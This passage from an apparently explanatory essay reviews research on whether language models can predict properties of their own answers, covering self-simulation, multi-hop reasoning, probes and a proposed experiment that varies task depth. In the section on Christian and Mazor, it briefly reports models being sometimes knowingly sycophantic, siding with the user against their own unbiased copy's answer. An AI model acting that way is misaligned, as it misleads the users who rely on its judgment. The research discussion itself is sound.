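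An informal test from September 2026 comes closer to counting the steps. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts written for the post. Each model answered every prompt at least 20 times, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every answer. In one group of questions, the model has to find the inventor an airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The questions differ in how many steps it takes to identify the city the airport serves.

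| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | Sol correct | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The author estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. Astra may have skipped some steps, and the author suspects the hop counts on the post's charts are off by one. Astra probably had not seen the questions in training, because the author made up many of them for this test.

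Counting the letters in a surname that appears nowhere in the prompt is close to a read-off step. Another question in the post is closer still. The model has to name a well-known physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. To answer, it has to form the name of the grain silently and use its first letters to find a person. Astra was right in all 20 attempts, and Sol in none. The question is about the world, so it doesn't test self-prediction, but Astra's result shows that at least one current model can form a word silently and use its spelling.

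The post also mentions early indications that Astra can, without written reasoning, do tasks that take people 30 minutes. If so, it has already passed the projection for 2030. The author suspects that looping helps, because each loop gives the network another chance to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes the same remedy. OpenAI has said it limited its use of the looped design, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026).

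These results weaken the objection that self-simulation is too much to do in one forward pass, at least for short answers and simple properties. They matter less for the models that Binder and colleagues tested in 2024, which could sometimes do two reasoning steps without writing anything down but often could not.

### Where GPT-3.5 failed

GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in predicting properties of its own answers. Felix Binder, the study's first author, described a result that may explain why in an online discussion of the paper. Models were much more accurate when asked only to reproduce the answer they would have given. GPT-3.5 in particular could reproduce its own behavior pretty well but struggled to extract a property from it.

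Reproducing its usual answer is poor evidence that a model has self-knowledge, because it can do so by answering the quoted question as usual. But it does show that GPT-3.5 could still form that answer under the hypothetical wording. In the notation of the formal statement, M(x) was available, so GPT-3.5 probably failed when it had to apply g.

A second remark also fits this explanation. Commenting on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a forum post about the study, one of the researchers wrote that GPT-3.5 was worse at predicting itself before finetuning than Llama 70B was at predicting GPT-3.5. This would be odd if the main difficulty were knowing what GPT-3.5 would say, but makes more sense if Llama was better at the rest of the task.

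GPT-3.5 might still fail either because it is bad at spelling in general or because it can spell a word only when the word is in the prompt. Researchers could tell which by asking it directly for the second letter of "Fuji". If it can answer that question but not the hypothetical one, the problem is using a word it has produced internally but not written down.

Newer models can predict words of their own answers without finetuning. Naphade and colleagues asked ten models to immediately name a particular word of their coming answer, and accuracy ranged from 38.2 percent (Hermes 4 405B) to 60.4 percent (Llama 3.3 70B). These averages include predictions of the first word, which a model can make just by starting its answer, so they don't show how well the models handle the separate step of picking out a word from an answer they haven't written.

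### The Second Chance Game

A model might also use an anticipated answer without describing it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested this with a game that involves no finetuning and no hypothetical questions. Ackerman recorded each model's answers to 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 factual questions, in multiple-choice and short-answer form. In a new conversation, Ackerman showed the model one of these questions again, told it that its earlier answer was incorrect, whether or not this was true, and asked it to choose a different answer. The model could not see its earlier answer, but it could silently work out what it would say and then avoid saying it.

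Models sometimes change their answers just because a prompt has new wording. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version, in which the message said that the response "was lost in transmission" and asked the model to choose again. The score compares the two rates of change:

score = (change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) / (1 − change rate in the neutral version)

For example, a model that changes 10 percent of its answers in the neutral version and 40 percent in the game scores 0.30 / 0.90, or about 0.33. A model that always avoids its earlier answer scores 1.

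Many models scored above zero, and newer and larger ones tended to do better. Even the best model changed its answers only about half as often as it should have.

A model could also score above zero without anticipating its answer by choosing at random, choosing an option it rates as implausible, or making its choices noisier. Ackerman tested these explanations on the multiple-choice questions, using the models for which option probabilities were available. Random choice did not fit, because the models with raised scores did better than chance on questions they had first answered wrongly. Choosing implausible options did not fit most models either, because their new answer was usually the option they had ranked second the first time.

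Noise was harder to rule out. Grok 3, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without its thinking mode spread their probabilities more evenly over the options in the game than in the first test. Most models with this pattern did not show it in the neutral version, which differs by only a few words. Ackerman suspects that these models add variability to make up for being unable to anticipate their answers. On both question sets, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had raised scores that none of the three strategies could explain.

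The models also changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain the first time. Ackerman expected the opposite, because a model should most easily avoid its first answer when it has a clear idea of what that answer was. In *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an earlier report on fewer models, uncertainty predicted fewer changes. The later result could come from a conflict between the instruction and the evidence for an answer. If a network computes strong support for option B, a message that its answer was incorrect may not override that support, particularly when B is right and the message is false. In that case, a low score doesn't mean that the network failed to anticipate its answer.

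The results for GPT-4.1 and the two GPT-4o models fit a simple form of self-simulation, in which the network scores the options as usual and then picks the runner-up. The read-off step would only have to exclude the top option, which is easier than spelling. But a model could also do well by avoiding the option that most AI systems would pick. Ackerman did not run an equivalent of cross-prediction, which would test whether another model could avoid GPT-4.1's answers equally well.

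### Swapping "Fuji" inside a hypothetical question

All of this evidence comes from what models write, which can't establish the mechanism behind the reports. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, points out that for any pattern of reports produced by reading an internal state, one can construct a mechanism that produces the same pattern from the prompt alone. The two mechanisms can be told apart only by intervening on the internal state.

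For self-simulation, the intervention would take place inside the hypothetical question about the second character:

1. Decode the states at each layer and check whether "Fuji" appears before "u" does.
2. Give the model a different unfinished sentence, which it completes with "Everest", and record the state in which that word forms.
3. Copy this state into the hypothetical question at the place where "Fuji" formed.
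4. Check whether the report changes from "u" to "v".

The recorded state should come from a plain sentence with no question about letters, so that the state can't already contain the answer "v". The researcher should also check that the same swap makes the model write "Everest" when it completes the original sentence directly. If the network applies g to whatever word it finds, the same swap should change its answer to a question about the first letter from "F" to "E".

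If the network had learned a direct link from the sentence to the letter, the swap should leave "u" in place. Outside inference is harder to rule out, because a network could form "Fuji" as a guess about what some AI system would write and then spell the guess. The state from the plain sentence helps rule it out because it comes from the process that produces the model's own answers. If the read-off step also works on that state, the ordinary answer and the report share at least that part of the network.

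As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run this test on a model that predicts its own answers. One of Binder's co-authors said in the forum discussion that the team did not know what was going on internally.

The closest experiment is in *Introspective Coupling* (2026), which used models trained to explain their own behavior on exam questions. The explanation request contains the original question, so the researchers could copy the same altered states into that question both when the model answered it and when it explained its behavior. How much each change shifted the answer correlated strongly with how much it shifted the explanation (r = 0.89). The correlation was 0.527 for a comparison model whose explanations did not follow its own behavior in the same way.

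This is good evidence that training can make reports and behavior depend on shared computation. But the researchers altered the question, which would change both the answer and the explanation even if the network computed them separately. The second model's correlation suggests that some of the link arises in this way. To show that the report depends on the answer itself, the researchers would have to keep the question the same and replace only the answer the network computes from it.

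Naphade and colleagues also used the logit lens on Qwen3-32B to compare its direct choice in an ethical dilemma with its prediction of what it would choose after written reasoning. The two diverged at layer 60. Copying the attention pattern, which determines how much the network draws on each earlier token, from the prediction run into the direct run accounted for 23.9 percent of the difference. The researchers did not look for or replace a silently formed answer, so their result doesn't show whether the prediction came from self-simulation.

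## Predicting long answers and reasoned conclusions

Silent two-step reasoning may be enough for a report about one word, but people usually want longer answers. If a network with 40 layers writes a 500-word story, which is about 650 tokens, the story can depend on about 26,000 layers of sequential computation. An immediate report about the story has to produce its first token after only 40 layers, so the network cannot, in general, work through the whole story first.

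A network can predict some facts about a long answer without a replay, but only if it has settled them by the time it has read the prompt. It can predict the opening word, because the first pass produces it. It might also predict the answer's length or a story's main character, if it settles these before it starts writing. And it might predict the verdict of a long argument, if the argument usually ends in the verdict the network first leaned toward.

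### What a network settles before it writes

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for such early decisions in open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They saved a model's internal states at the end of the prompt, let the model write its answer, and trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict a feature of the answer from the saved states alone. The features included the number of tokens in the answer, the animal in a story, and the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. The probes predicted all of these better than chance, and mostly still did on prompts from a different dataset. *LARFT* (2026) reports that, from around layer 10 upwards, a model's state at the first generated token correlates with the final length of its answer.

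A successful probe doesn't prove that the network has a plan. Almost any model will write a long answer to a request for a detailed proof, and a probe could learn this from how the states represent the request. The probe would then be doing outside inference. *Why2Speak* (2026) controls for this in a model that must decide whether to act or abstain, by comparing the probe with a predictor that sees only the text. Through the first three quarters of the model's written reasoning, the probe's AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as the text predictor's 0.631. At the end of the reasoning it was 0.976. If this model had tried to predict its decision in advance, its internal states would have helped it little.

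Other models seem to decide much earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on models' internal states that could sometimes predict whether a model would use a tool, such as a search engine, before it had written any reasoning. They then shifted the states along the direction the probe had found. This reversed the behavior in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. This is better evidence of an early decision than a probe alone, because changing the states changed the behavior. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that the first step of a model's reasoning closely resembles its final conclusion, and that a wrong first step usually leads to a wrong answer.

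The type of task may explain the disagreement. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 12 tasks, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained on the same tasks. In one task, Parity, the model must say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. Without written reasoning, the models did little better than chance. When they counted in writing, the accuracy of a probe for the final answer stayed near 50 percent until the last digit and then rose above 90 percent. On simpler tasks, such as questions of common knowledge, the early states contained a rough hint of the final answer.

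A network can therefore predict its reasoned answer fairly well on questions it could roughly answer in one pass. For Parity, the answer doesn't seem to exist anywhere in the network until the model has finished counting, so neither self-simulation nor direct access could provide it earlier.

### Reviews, stories and word counts

Binder and colleagues tested whether models could predict three properties of their own longer answers. For example, a model had to predict whether its review of an obscure Peruvian film would be positive or negative, when the instructions asked for strong approval or disapproval in under 100 words. Another prompt asked for the full name of the main character in a 500-word detective story it would write. A third asked whether its short paragraph on photosynthesis would have 1 to 10 words, 11 to 20, or more than 20. They found that most of their models predicted these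 properties no better than always guessing the most common answer.

They suggest that these properties are hard to predict because the network would have to simulate many tokens in one forward pass. The letters and words in their main experiment depend only on the start of an answer, but the sentiment of a review can depend on all of it. This explanation follows naturally from self-simulation, and the length limit makes it plausible.

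The length of an answer is a poor guide to how far ahead the network must look. A detective story often names its detective in the first sentence, and a review that has to be strongly for or against a film will probably show which within a few words. Binder and colleagues' list of failures also includes a property of very short answers, whether the model's one-letter reply to an exam question would be correct. They point out elsewhere that this property depends on the correct answer, which the model can't access directly. At least one failure on the list therefore has a cause other than length.

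Alternatively, the network may contain the relevant information but not use it in its report. Dong and colleagues asked their models to estimate the length of their answers before writing them. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most of the finetuned models did only slightly better, although probes could recover the length from the same models' internal states. Binder and colleagues' models might have failed in the same way, if the main character's name was already determined but did not influence the report. The comparison isn't exact, because Dong and colleagues did not train their models to report on themselves. To separate the two explanations, researchers could run a probe on a model with self-prediction training. If the probe found the main character's name before the story began and the model still reported a different one, the error would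 not be due to having to simulate too many tokens.

We may learn little about the models from their failure to predict word counts. A short paragraph on photosynthesis will almost always have more than 20 words, so even a good predictor can hardly do better than always guessing the most common answer. By contrast, a model that knows nothing about the film it is asked to review has little reason to prefer praise to criticism. The words "previously, you were asked" could be enough to change its choice, which would make even a faithful simulation wrong.

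### A later word and a later decision

Naphade and colleagues tested longer predictions in models without special finetuning. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks. In two, the model has to predict its own answer. In another, it has to pick out which of several similar prompts produced a text, and in the last, it has to write clues that let a fresh copy of itself guess a secret word.

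In the first prediction task, a model immediately names the K-th word of its coming answer. K runs from 1 to 10 in the paper's main text but only from 1 to 3 in the appendix. If the appendix is right, the task covers only the first three words of an answer. Naphade and colleagues don't compare the scores with a baseline of guessing common words. The prompt also gives "The" as an example of the reply format, and a model that copied it would sometimes be right, since many answers begin with that word. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether models can predict later words. In Binder and colleagues' study, even a trained Llama rarely predicted its third word correctly.

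The second task, about ethical dilemmas, looks much further ahead. Each dilemma offers two actions, A and B. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 750 of them, and the researchers kept the 196 on which three other evaluations of the choice, by Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, Kimi-K2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, differed most. They then collected three probability distributions over A and B from the model under test:

- p, the model's decision after written reasoning, averaged over 10 attempts
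- p′, the model's immediate prediction of what it would decide after written reasoning
- p*, the model's immediate decision when asked about the dilemma directly

They measured the distance between distributions with the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(p || q) = p(A) ln(p(A)/q(A)) + p(B) ln(p(B)/q(B))

The KL divergence KL(p || q) is 0 when q matches p, and it grows quickly when q gives a low probability to an outcome that is likely under p. For example, suppose a model choosing between A and B gives A a probability of 90 percent after reasoning (p). It had predicted 80 percent (p′), but it gives 60 percent when asked directly (p*). Then KL(p || p′) is about 0.04 and KL(p || p*) is about 0.23, so the prediction is much closer to the reasoned decision than the direct answer is.

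The comparison with p* controls for the possibility that a model predicts its reasoned decision by deciding immediately and reporting the result. In that case, p′ would equal p* and the two divergences would be the same. If KL(p || p′) is lower than KL(p || p*), the model's prediction is closer to its reasoned decision than its immediate choice is.

Naphade and colleagues measured p for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at five reasoning-effort settings, from none to extra high. The average KL(p || p′) was much lower than the average KL(p || p*). They conclude that the result "definitively shows" that models have latent access to their long-term behavior, and suggest that developers could use this access to detect harmful decisions before a model acts on them.

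### Predicting the verdict without knowing oneself

The conclusion is too strong because a model could produce this result from general knowledge of how AI systems reason. The prediction prompt encourages this by directing the model to focus on its "biases and tendencies as an AI model". For instance, if GPT-5.2 has learned that careful reasoning usually leads AI systems to favor honesty over loyalty, it can use this to predict its answer to a dilemma without access to its own future reasoning.

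An even simpler strategy, always guessing 50 percent, could produce a lower divergence. Suppose a model's immediate answers tend to be extreme and reasoning makes them more balanced. On one dilemma, it gives option A a probability of 98 percent immediately and 60 percent after reasoning, so KL(p || p*) is about 0.90. Guessing 50 percent without reading the dilemma gives a divergence of only 0.02. Naphade and colleagues don't report whether GPT-5.2's immediate answers were more extreme than its reasoned ones, or how well a constant guess would do. A model that has merely learned to predict more balanced conclusions from careful reasoning would pass their test.

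Naphade and colleagues checked whether models predict themselves better than other models predict them. Across all four tasks, models were better on average at predicting themselves (p-value 0.021), and the researchers take this as evidence of privileged access.

This comparison is weaker than Binder and colleagues' cross-prediction test because here the other models had no examples of the first model's answers to learn from. If each model simply made the choice that seemed right to it, the first model would usually come closer to its own later decision than the others would, even without knowing where its reasoning would lead. The p-value also combines the two prediction tasks with the paraphrase and clue tasks, so it doesn't establish an advantage on the dilemmas alone.

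The comparison of divergences uses GPT-5.2, but the comparison between models does not include it. Nobody has therefore shown that another model, given the same prediction prompt, would predict GPT-5.2's reasoned decisions less accurately than GPT-5.2 does.

Naphade and colleagues argue that their tasks leave little room for general knowledge, because different models give different answers. But for the dilemmas, the two most similar responses among 11 models had an average similarity of 0.94 out of 1, the highest of the four tasks. The measure compares the wording and subject of two texts, so two very similar responses could still recommend different actions. The high similarity therefore doesn't prove that the models agreed, but it also doesn't support the claim that their decisions were highly distinct.

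A more convincing test would use dilemmas on which a model's reasoned decision differs from both its immediate choice and the reasoned decisions of other models. Neither general knowledge nor the immediate choice would then give the right prediction. If the model still predicted its own decision better than a second model trained on many of the first model's past decisions, privileged access would be a good explanation.

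### Attention near the top of the network

Naphade and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-32B for the source of the improved predictions. The prediction run and the direct run diverged only at layer 60 of 64. At that layer, the last token gave 5.9 percent of its attention to itself in the direct run but only 0.8 percent in the prediction run, where its attention was more spread out over the prompt. They call this *attention diffusion*, and it accounts for only 23.9 percent of the difference between the two runs.

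The paper's main text and a chart caption are inconsistent about the spread of attention, which is measured by *entropy*. Entropy is higher when attention is more evenly distributed. Attention divided equally among four tokens has an entropy of 1.39 in natural units, while attention with 97 percent on one token and 1 percent on each of the others has an entropy of 0.17. According to the main text, attention diffusion requires the prediction run to have lower entropy than the direct run, but the prediction run is described in the caption as more spread out, which means higher entropy. The description of diffusion only makes sense with the higher value, so "lower" is probably a slip. The average difference across dilemmas was 0.5326. In natural units, this is like spreading attention over about 1.7 times as many tokens.

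Even with that correction, the measurement doesn't show that the network predicted itself. The prediction prompt is longer than the direct one, so the last token has more text to attend to, and length alone could explain some of the increase in entropy. Naphade and colleagues conjecture that attention diffusion makes the network consider the dilemma more carefully and broadly, as it would in written reasoning. If they are right, the prediction prompt produces a better immediate decision, which is closer to the reasoned one because both take more of the dilemma into account. No part of the network would have to represent what the model will later conclude.

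One could call this a shortened self-simulation, since the network uses its ordinary machinery for judging dilemmas and reports the result. But it would then be simulating the decision it can reach in one pass, which would differ from the decision it reaches after several hundred tokens of reasoning if that reasoning turns up something unexpected halfway through.

### Running a copy and reading its answer

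A model can avoid the limits of a single pass by running itself on the original question and reading the answer, if it has the means to do so. Brian Christian and Matan Mazor tested this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using decisions that should not depend on a person's race or gender. They took 65 yes-or-no scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan, from an existing dataset on discrimination by language models, corrected errors in them, and varied the person's race and gender to get 520 prompts. They also gave the model each scenario without this information, so they could see what it would decide if it did not know the person's race or gender.

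They then showed the model the full scenario and asked what it would have decided if it had not known the person's race or gender. This is a hypothetical question about a one-word answer, and a single pass would be enough to answer the blind scenario. The table shows the average distance from the blind decision for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, measured in *logits* (the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no").

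| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full scenario, no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Full scenario, told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Full scenario, told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Full scenario, asked what it would have decided without knowing | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Full and blind scenarios, told to consider only the blind one | 3.81 | 7.25 |

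Both models were furthest from their blind decision when they tried to predict it. For Qwen, an average error of 1.34 logits means the odds were off by a factor of almost 4, and 5.46 logits means a factor of about 235. A large error in logits may not change the answer, because a model can be almost certain of "yes" at both values. But the question also made the models much more likely to say "yes" where they would have said "no" when blind.

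This failure is unrelated to the length of the answer. In Binder and colleagues' hypothetical questions, the network receives the whole object-level question as a quotation. Here, it has to work out what the question would be if some of the information in its prompt were removed. Even when the blind scenario was in the prompt, the models did worse than with no instruction, probably because the earlier text and the instruction to imagine not having seen it still affected the answer. These models had no self-prediction training, and Binder and colleagues' models also predicted themselves poorly before training.

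Christian and Mazor next gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its response. In one test, the researchers supplied the copy's blind answer themselves, so that mistakes in writing the request would not affect the result. The models usually adopted this answer. Their decisions were then closer to the true blind decisions than they had been with no instruction, and they no longer showed a significant bias for or against any group.

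The models did less well when they had to use the tool on their own. After the question about not knowing race and gender, GPT-4.1 called its copy 35 percent of the time and Qwen 8 percent. Gendered pronouns remained in 18 percent of GPT-4.1's calls and 65 percent of Qwen's. Sometimes the model sent the scenario without the question, as if the copy could see the whole conversation.

A model can also see the copy's answer and not follow it. In a second experiment, Christian and Mazor gave the model 60 disputes, such as two roommates arguing about cleaning, and asked it to choose a side. The copy did not know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed its copy 83 percent of the time when the copy agreed with the user and 76 percent when it did not. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. But two of their three instructions asked for a fair decision,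 not for a prediction of what the model would say if it did not know the user's side. Under those instructions, a model that departs from its copy's answer may be making a biased decision without misreporting anything about itself.

A model could also predict the detective's name in a 500-word story by calling a copy of itself, since the copy can take all the forward passes it needs to write the story and the model can then read the name from the text. Christian and Mazor tested only one-word answers. If the model samples its words, the detective in the copy's story may have a different name from the one in the model's next story, so the model would have to call several copies and count the names to estimate how likely each one is.

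## An experiment that varies how deep the task is

Long answers are a crude test of how much a network can compute in one forward pass, because a one-word answer can also require a deep computation. If self-simulation fails for lack of layers, reports about one-word answers should become less accurate as researchers add steps needed to reach the answer.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have varied depth in this way. The design below is therefore a proposal, and the accuracies in its worked examples are invented.

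Two studies come fairly close. Naphade and colleagues asked models to name a later word of their own answer, but they don't report accuracy for each position. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) had models rank four exam questions by how difficult each would be for them. The true ranking depended first on whether the model answered correctly and then on how many tokens it wrote. Four models that write out their reasoning averaged 68.3 percent on this test, and four comparable models without written reasoning averaged 68.7 percent, although the reasoning models were better at the exam questions (88.2 against 80.1 percent). The experimenters did not set the number of steps, and a model could rank the questions from a general idea of what is hard.

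### Adding steps before and after the answer

Researchers should vary the number of steps needed to produce the answer separately from the number needed to derive the property from it. Otherwise they could mistake a model that can't count the vowels in its answer for one that can't simulate the answer.

Researchers could vary the number of steps needed to reach the answer by giving the model the same list of facts about made-up people every time and changing only the question. In the list, Tom's teacher is Mina, and Mina lives in Australia. Other sentences give the teachers, neighbors and countries of other people.

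| Steps | Object-level question | What the network has to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name an animal that lives in Australia. | an animal |
| 2 | Name an animal that lives in Mina's country. | Australia, then an animal |
| 3 | Name an animal that lives in the country of Tom's teacher. | Mina, then Australia, then an animal |

Suppose the model answers "wombat". The last step is a free choice because, if only one answer were correct, any model that could follow the facts could predict it. The choice is the same in all three questions, so an observer who has worked out that the country is Australia has about the same chance of guessing the animal each time.

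The prompt should contain the facts because models combine remembered facts much less reliably. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested how well DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answer questions without written reasoning. When the prompt contained the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 similar chains of facts, all three models correctly answered at least 94 percent of questions with up to three steps. When they had to recall real facts, they correctly answered 37 to 64 percent of two-step questions and at most 12 percent of questions with four or more steps, although they knew every fact.

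*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions that chain remembered facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of two-step questions and 34 percent of three-step questions correctly, while Opus 4 answered 31 percent and 7 percent. Gould and colleagues found that some newer models can follow five or six steps, so researchers would have to adjust the number of steps for each model.

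The number of steps is only a rough measure of depth. In another *ImplicitHop* test, on artificial networks of linked points, the same three models almost always named a point one link away but named a point two links away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. Before the main experiment, researchers should therefore check how well the model answers each object-level question directly. With an open model, they could also use the logit lens to find the layer where the animal appears.

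To vary the steps after the answer, they could ask hypothetical questions about different properties:

- What would your answer be?
- Would your answer start with a letter from A to M?
- Would your answer contain an odd number of vowels?

For "wombat", the last two answers are both no. The vowel question should take more layers than the first-letter question, since the network has to find the vowels and count them. Researchers can check this by asking both questions about a word printed in the prompt. The first question in the set needs no read-off step, so it gives an estimate, perhaps too high, of how often the model forms its usual answer under the hypothetical wording.

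If a model simulates itself, finding the animal and computing a property of it must both fit within the network's layers. Suppose a network has 40 layers, and the animal forms at layer 20, 26 or 32 when finding it takes one, two or three steps. If the first letter takes 5 more layers and the vowel count takes 12, the network can report the letter in all three cases. It can report the vowel count after one or two steps but not after three, which would take 44 layers. As steps are added, reports of the vowel count should therefore fail before reports of the first letter. Looking up a stored self-description would not produce this pattern.

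### How fast accuracy should fall

Let s be the chance that the silently formed answer matches the answer the model gives when asked directly. Let e be the chance that the read-off step then gives the correct property. Both succeed with probability s·e. In the remaining cases the report is a guess, which is right with probability c. This gives

accuracy = s·e + (1 − s·e)·c

For a yes-or-no property that is equally often true and false, c is 0.5. Suppose e is 0.9 and s falls from 0.9 to 0.5 as the answer gets deeper. With one step, accuracy is 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.905.

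| Steps to the answer | s | s·e | Accuracy under self-simulation | Accuracy under a stored self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 90.5% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 81.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 72.5% | 80% |

The last column assumes that the network has a stored description that fits the model's answers 80 percent of the time, and that it can look this description up equally easily for every question. With 400 questions at each depth, the 9-point difference between one step and two would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so the experiment could detect it.

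The formula can also be used to calculate s·e from a model's accuracy. If a model is 81.5 percent accurate and c is 0.5, then s·e is (0.815 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.63. If the model also reproduces its whole answer 70 percent of the time, s is about 0.7, so e is about 0.9. Researchers can then tell whether the loss comes from forming the answer or from reading off the property.

The prediction of a falling line depends on s falling as the task gets deeper. Under the self-simulation hypothesis, s need not fall while the network has spare layers, so a flat line over easy questions is consistent with both accounts. Researchers therefore need to know at what depth the network runs out of layers. They could test this with a factual question that takes the same number of steps, such as whether the capital of the country of Tom's teacher has an odd number of vowels. If accuracy on this question falls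 at three steps while the accuracy of self-reports stays flat, the network is probably not working out its own answer to make the report.

The formula also assumes that s and e are independent and that e is constant, which is probably too simple. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites evidence that higher layers often fail to use an intermediate answer even when the network has retrieved it correctly. An animal that the model settles on only in a late layer may likewise be harder to spell. If e fell from 0.9 to 0.8 and then 0.6 while s fell as before, accuracy would be 90.5, 78 and 65 percent, a steeper decline than in the table.

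The size of the decline also depends on the guessing rate. If the correct answer were "yes" for 80 percent of the questions, c could be 0.8, and the accuracies in the table would be 96.2, 92.6 and 89 percent, a decline of about 7 points instead of 18. Each property should therefore be true for about half of the model's answers at every depth. Even then, c is an approximation, because a wrong silent answer can share the property by coincidence, as when "koala" and "kangaroo" both start with K.

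### What the other accounts predict

A falling line would count against a stored description, but it could also come from outside inference, because an outside guesser would have to go through the same steps to work out the country. Researchers would therefore need to vary the depth, make comparisons like those Binder and colleagues used, and analyze the mistakes.

| Account | As the answer gets deeper | Self-prediction against cross-prediction | After finetuning changes the answers | Mistaken reports |
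|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-simulation | Accuracy holds while there are enough layers, then falls | Self-prediction is better where the models' answers differ, but the advantage shrinks with depth | Reports follow the new answers | Reports fit one silently formed answer |
| Stored self-description | Accuracy is flat | No advantage over a model that has learned the same facts | Reports fit the old answers until training updates the description | Reports fit the model's usual choice and miss exceptions |
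| Monitoring of an internal state | Accuracy holds until the state forms too late to report | Self-prediction is better | Reports follow the new state | Reports fit the monitored state |
| Outside inference | Accuracy falls if guessing takes the same steps | No advantage | Reports change only if the general guess changes | Reports fit what AI systems usually answer |

GPT-4o's reports moved towards its new answers after further finetuning, as self-simulation predicts, but that experiment did not vary depth. If self-simulation was the cause, the reports should follow the new answers closely on one-step questions and less closely on three-step questions.

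The model's mistakes could be more informative than its accuracy. Suppose the list of facts also includes that Tom's neighbor lives in Canada, and the model confuses the teacher with the neighbor and answers "beaver" when asked directly. A self-simulating network would probably make the same mistake when asked hypothetically and report that its answer starts with a letter from A to M. That report would be correct, because the question is about what the model would answer. An outside observer who followed the facts correctly would expect an Australian animal and could easily be wrong about the letter.

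If the slip occurs only under the hypothetical wording, the model's direct answer is "wombat" but its reports should still fit "beaver". Researchers could ask for the first letter, the number of letters and the number of vowels in three separate conversations. Replies of "B", "six" and "three" would suggest that all three came from the same word. If the first reply were "W" instead, that would suggest that the network formed "wombat" and miscounted its vowels. The comparison works best if the network forms the animal's name while it processes the quoted question, because the text up to that point is the same in all three conversations.

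The pattern can be measured even if nobody can identify the wrong word. Suppose a model is 75 percent accurate on each of two unrelated yes-or-no properties. If it always reads properties off correctly but forms the wrong animal half the time, both reports are wrong in 12.5 percent of cases, because two reports about a wrong animal have a 25 percent chance of both being false. If it always forms the right animal but the read-off step fails half the time, independently for each property, both reports are wrong in 6.25 percent of cases. A word that is hard to spell may cause several read-off errors at once, so researchers should ask the same questions about the printed word for comparison.

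None of these measurements can reliably distinguish self-simulation from monitoring, because an inclination that the model monitors would also take layers to form and would change along with the answer. Singh and colleagues also ask for evidence about the model's internal organization. In this experiment, that evidence would have to come from changing the silent answer inside an open model.

### Other reasons for a falling line

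The model's choices may become harder to predict as questions get deeper, even for an observer with unlimited time. To test this, researchers could train a second model on the first model's answers and let it write out its reasoning, so that it can work out that the country is Australia at every depth. If its accuracy still falls with depth, the choices themselves have become less predictable. A version that must answer immediately would show how much accuracy an outside predictor loses when limited to one forward pass. Singh and colleagues also describe Song and colleagues' stricter requirement that a model predict itself more reliably than any process available to a third party using no more computation.

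An unrelated model is a weak comparison, since Lindsey reports the objection that a model may predict itself better only because it is most similar to itself. The second model should therefore be made from the same original model with slightly different finetuning. Researchers would score both models only on questions where their own answers differ.

They should also ask which animal an AI system in general would name. *Strangers to Themselves* found that the largest models' predictions were just as accurate when the question did not refer to the model itself, and that they fit smaller models' behavior about as well as their own. If answers to the general question are as accurate as the self-reports at every depth, outside inference is enough to explain the reports. The researchers could also test a simple classifier that sees only the words of the prompt. Singh and colleagues found that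 such classifiers matched or beat language models on tasks that other researchers had taken as evidence of self-knowledge.

Answers also vary between runs. Binder noted in an online discussion that OpenAI's models do not always repeat their answers even at temperature 0, probably because of how the system batches requests, and that this limits how accurate self-prediction can be. If a model answers "wombat" in 70 percent of runs and "koala" in 30 percent, a perfect report of the most likely animal will match a single run only 70 percent of the time. Deeper questions may produce less stable answers, which would make even perfect self-reports appear less accurate.

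Researchers could ask the model each object-level question 20 times, then compare depths using sets of questions with equally stable answers. Dropping every question with an unstable answer would be simpler, but it would remove more of the deep questions, and the ones left would be unusually easy. Researchers could also compare the probabilities in the reports with the frequencies of the direct answers, as Binder and colleagues did.

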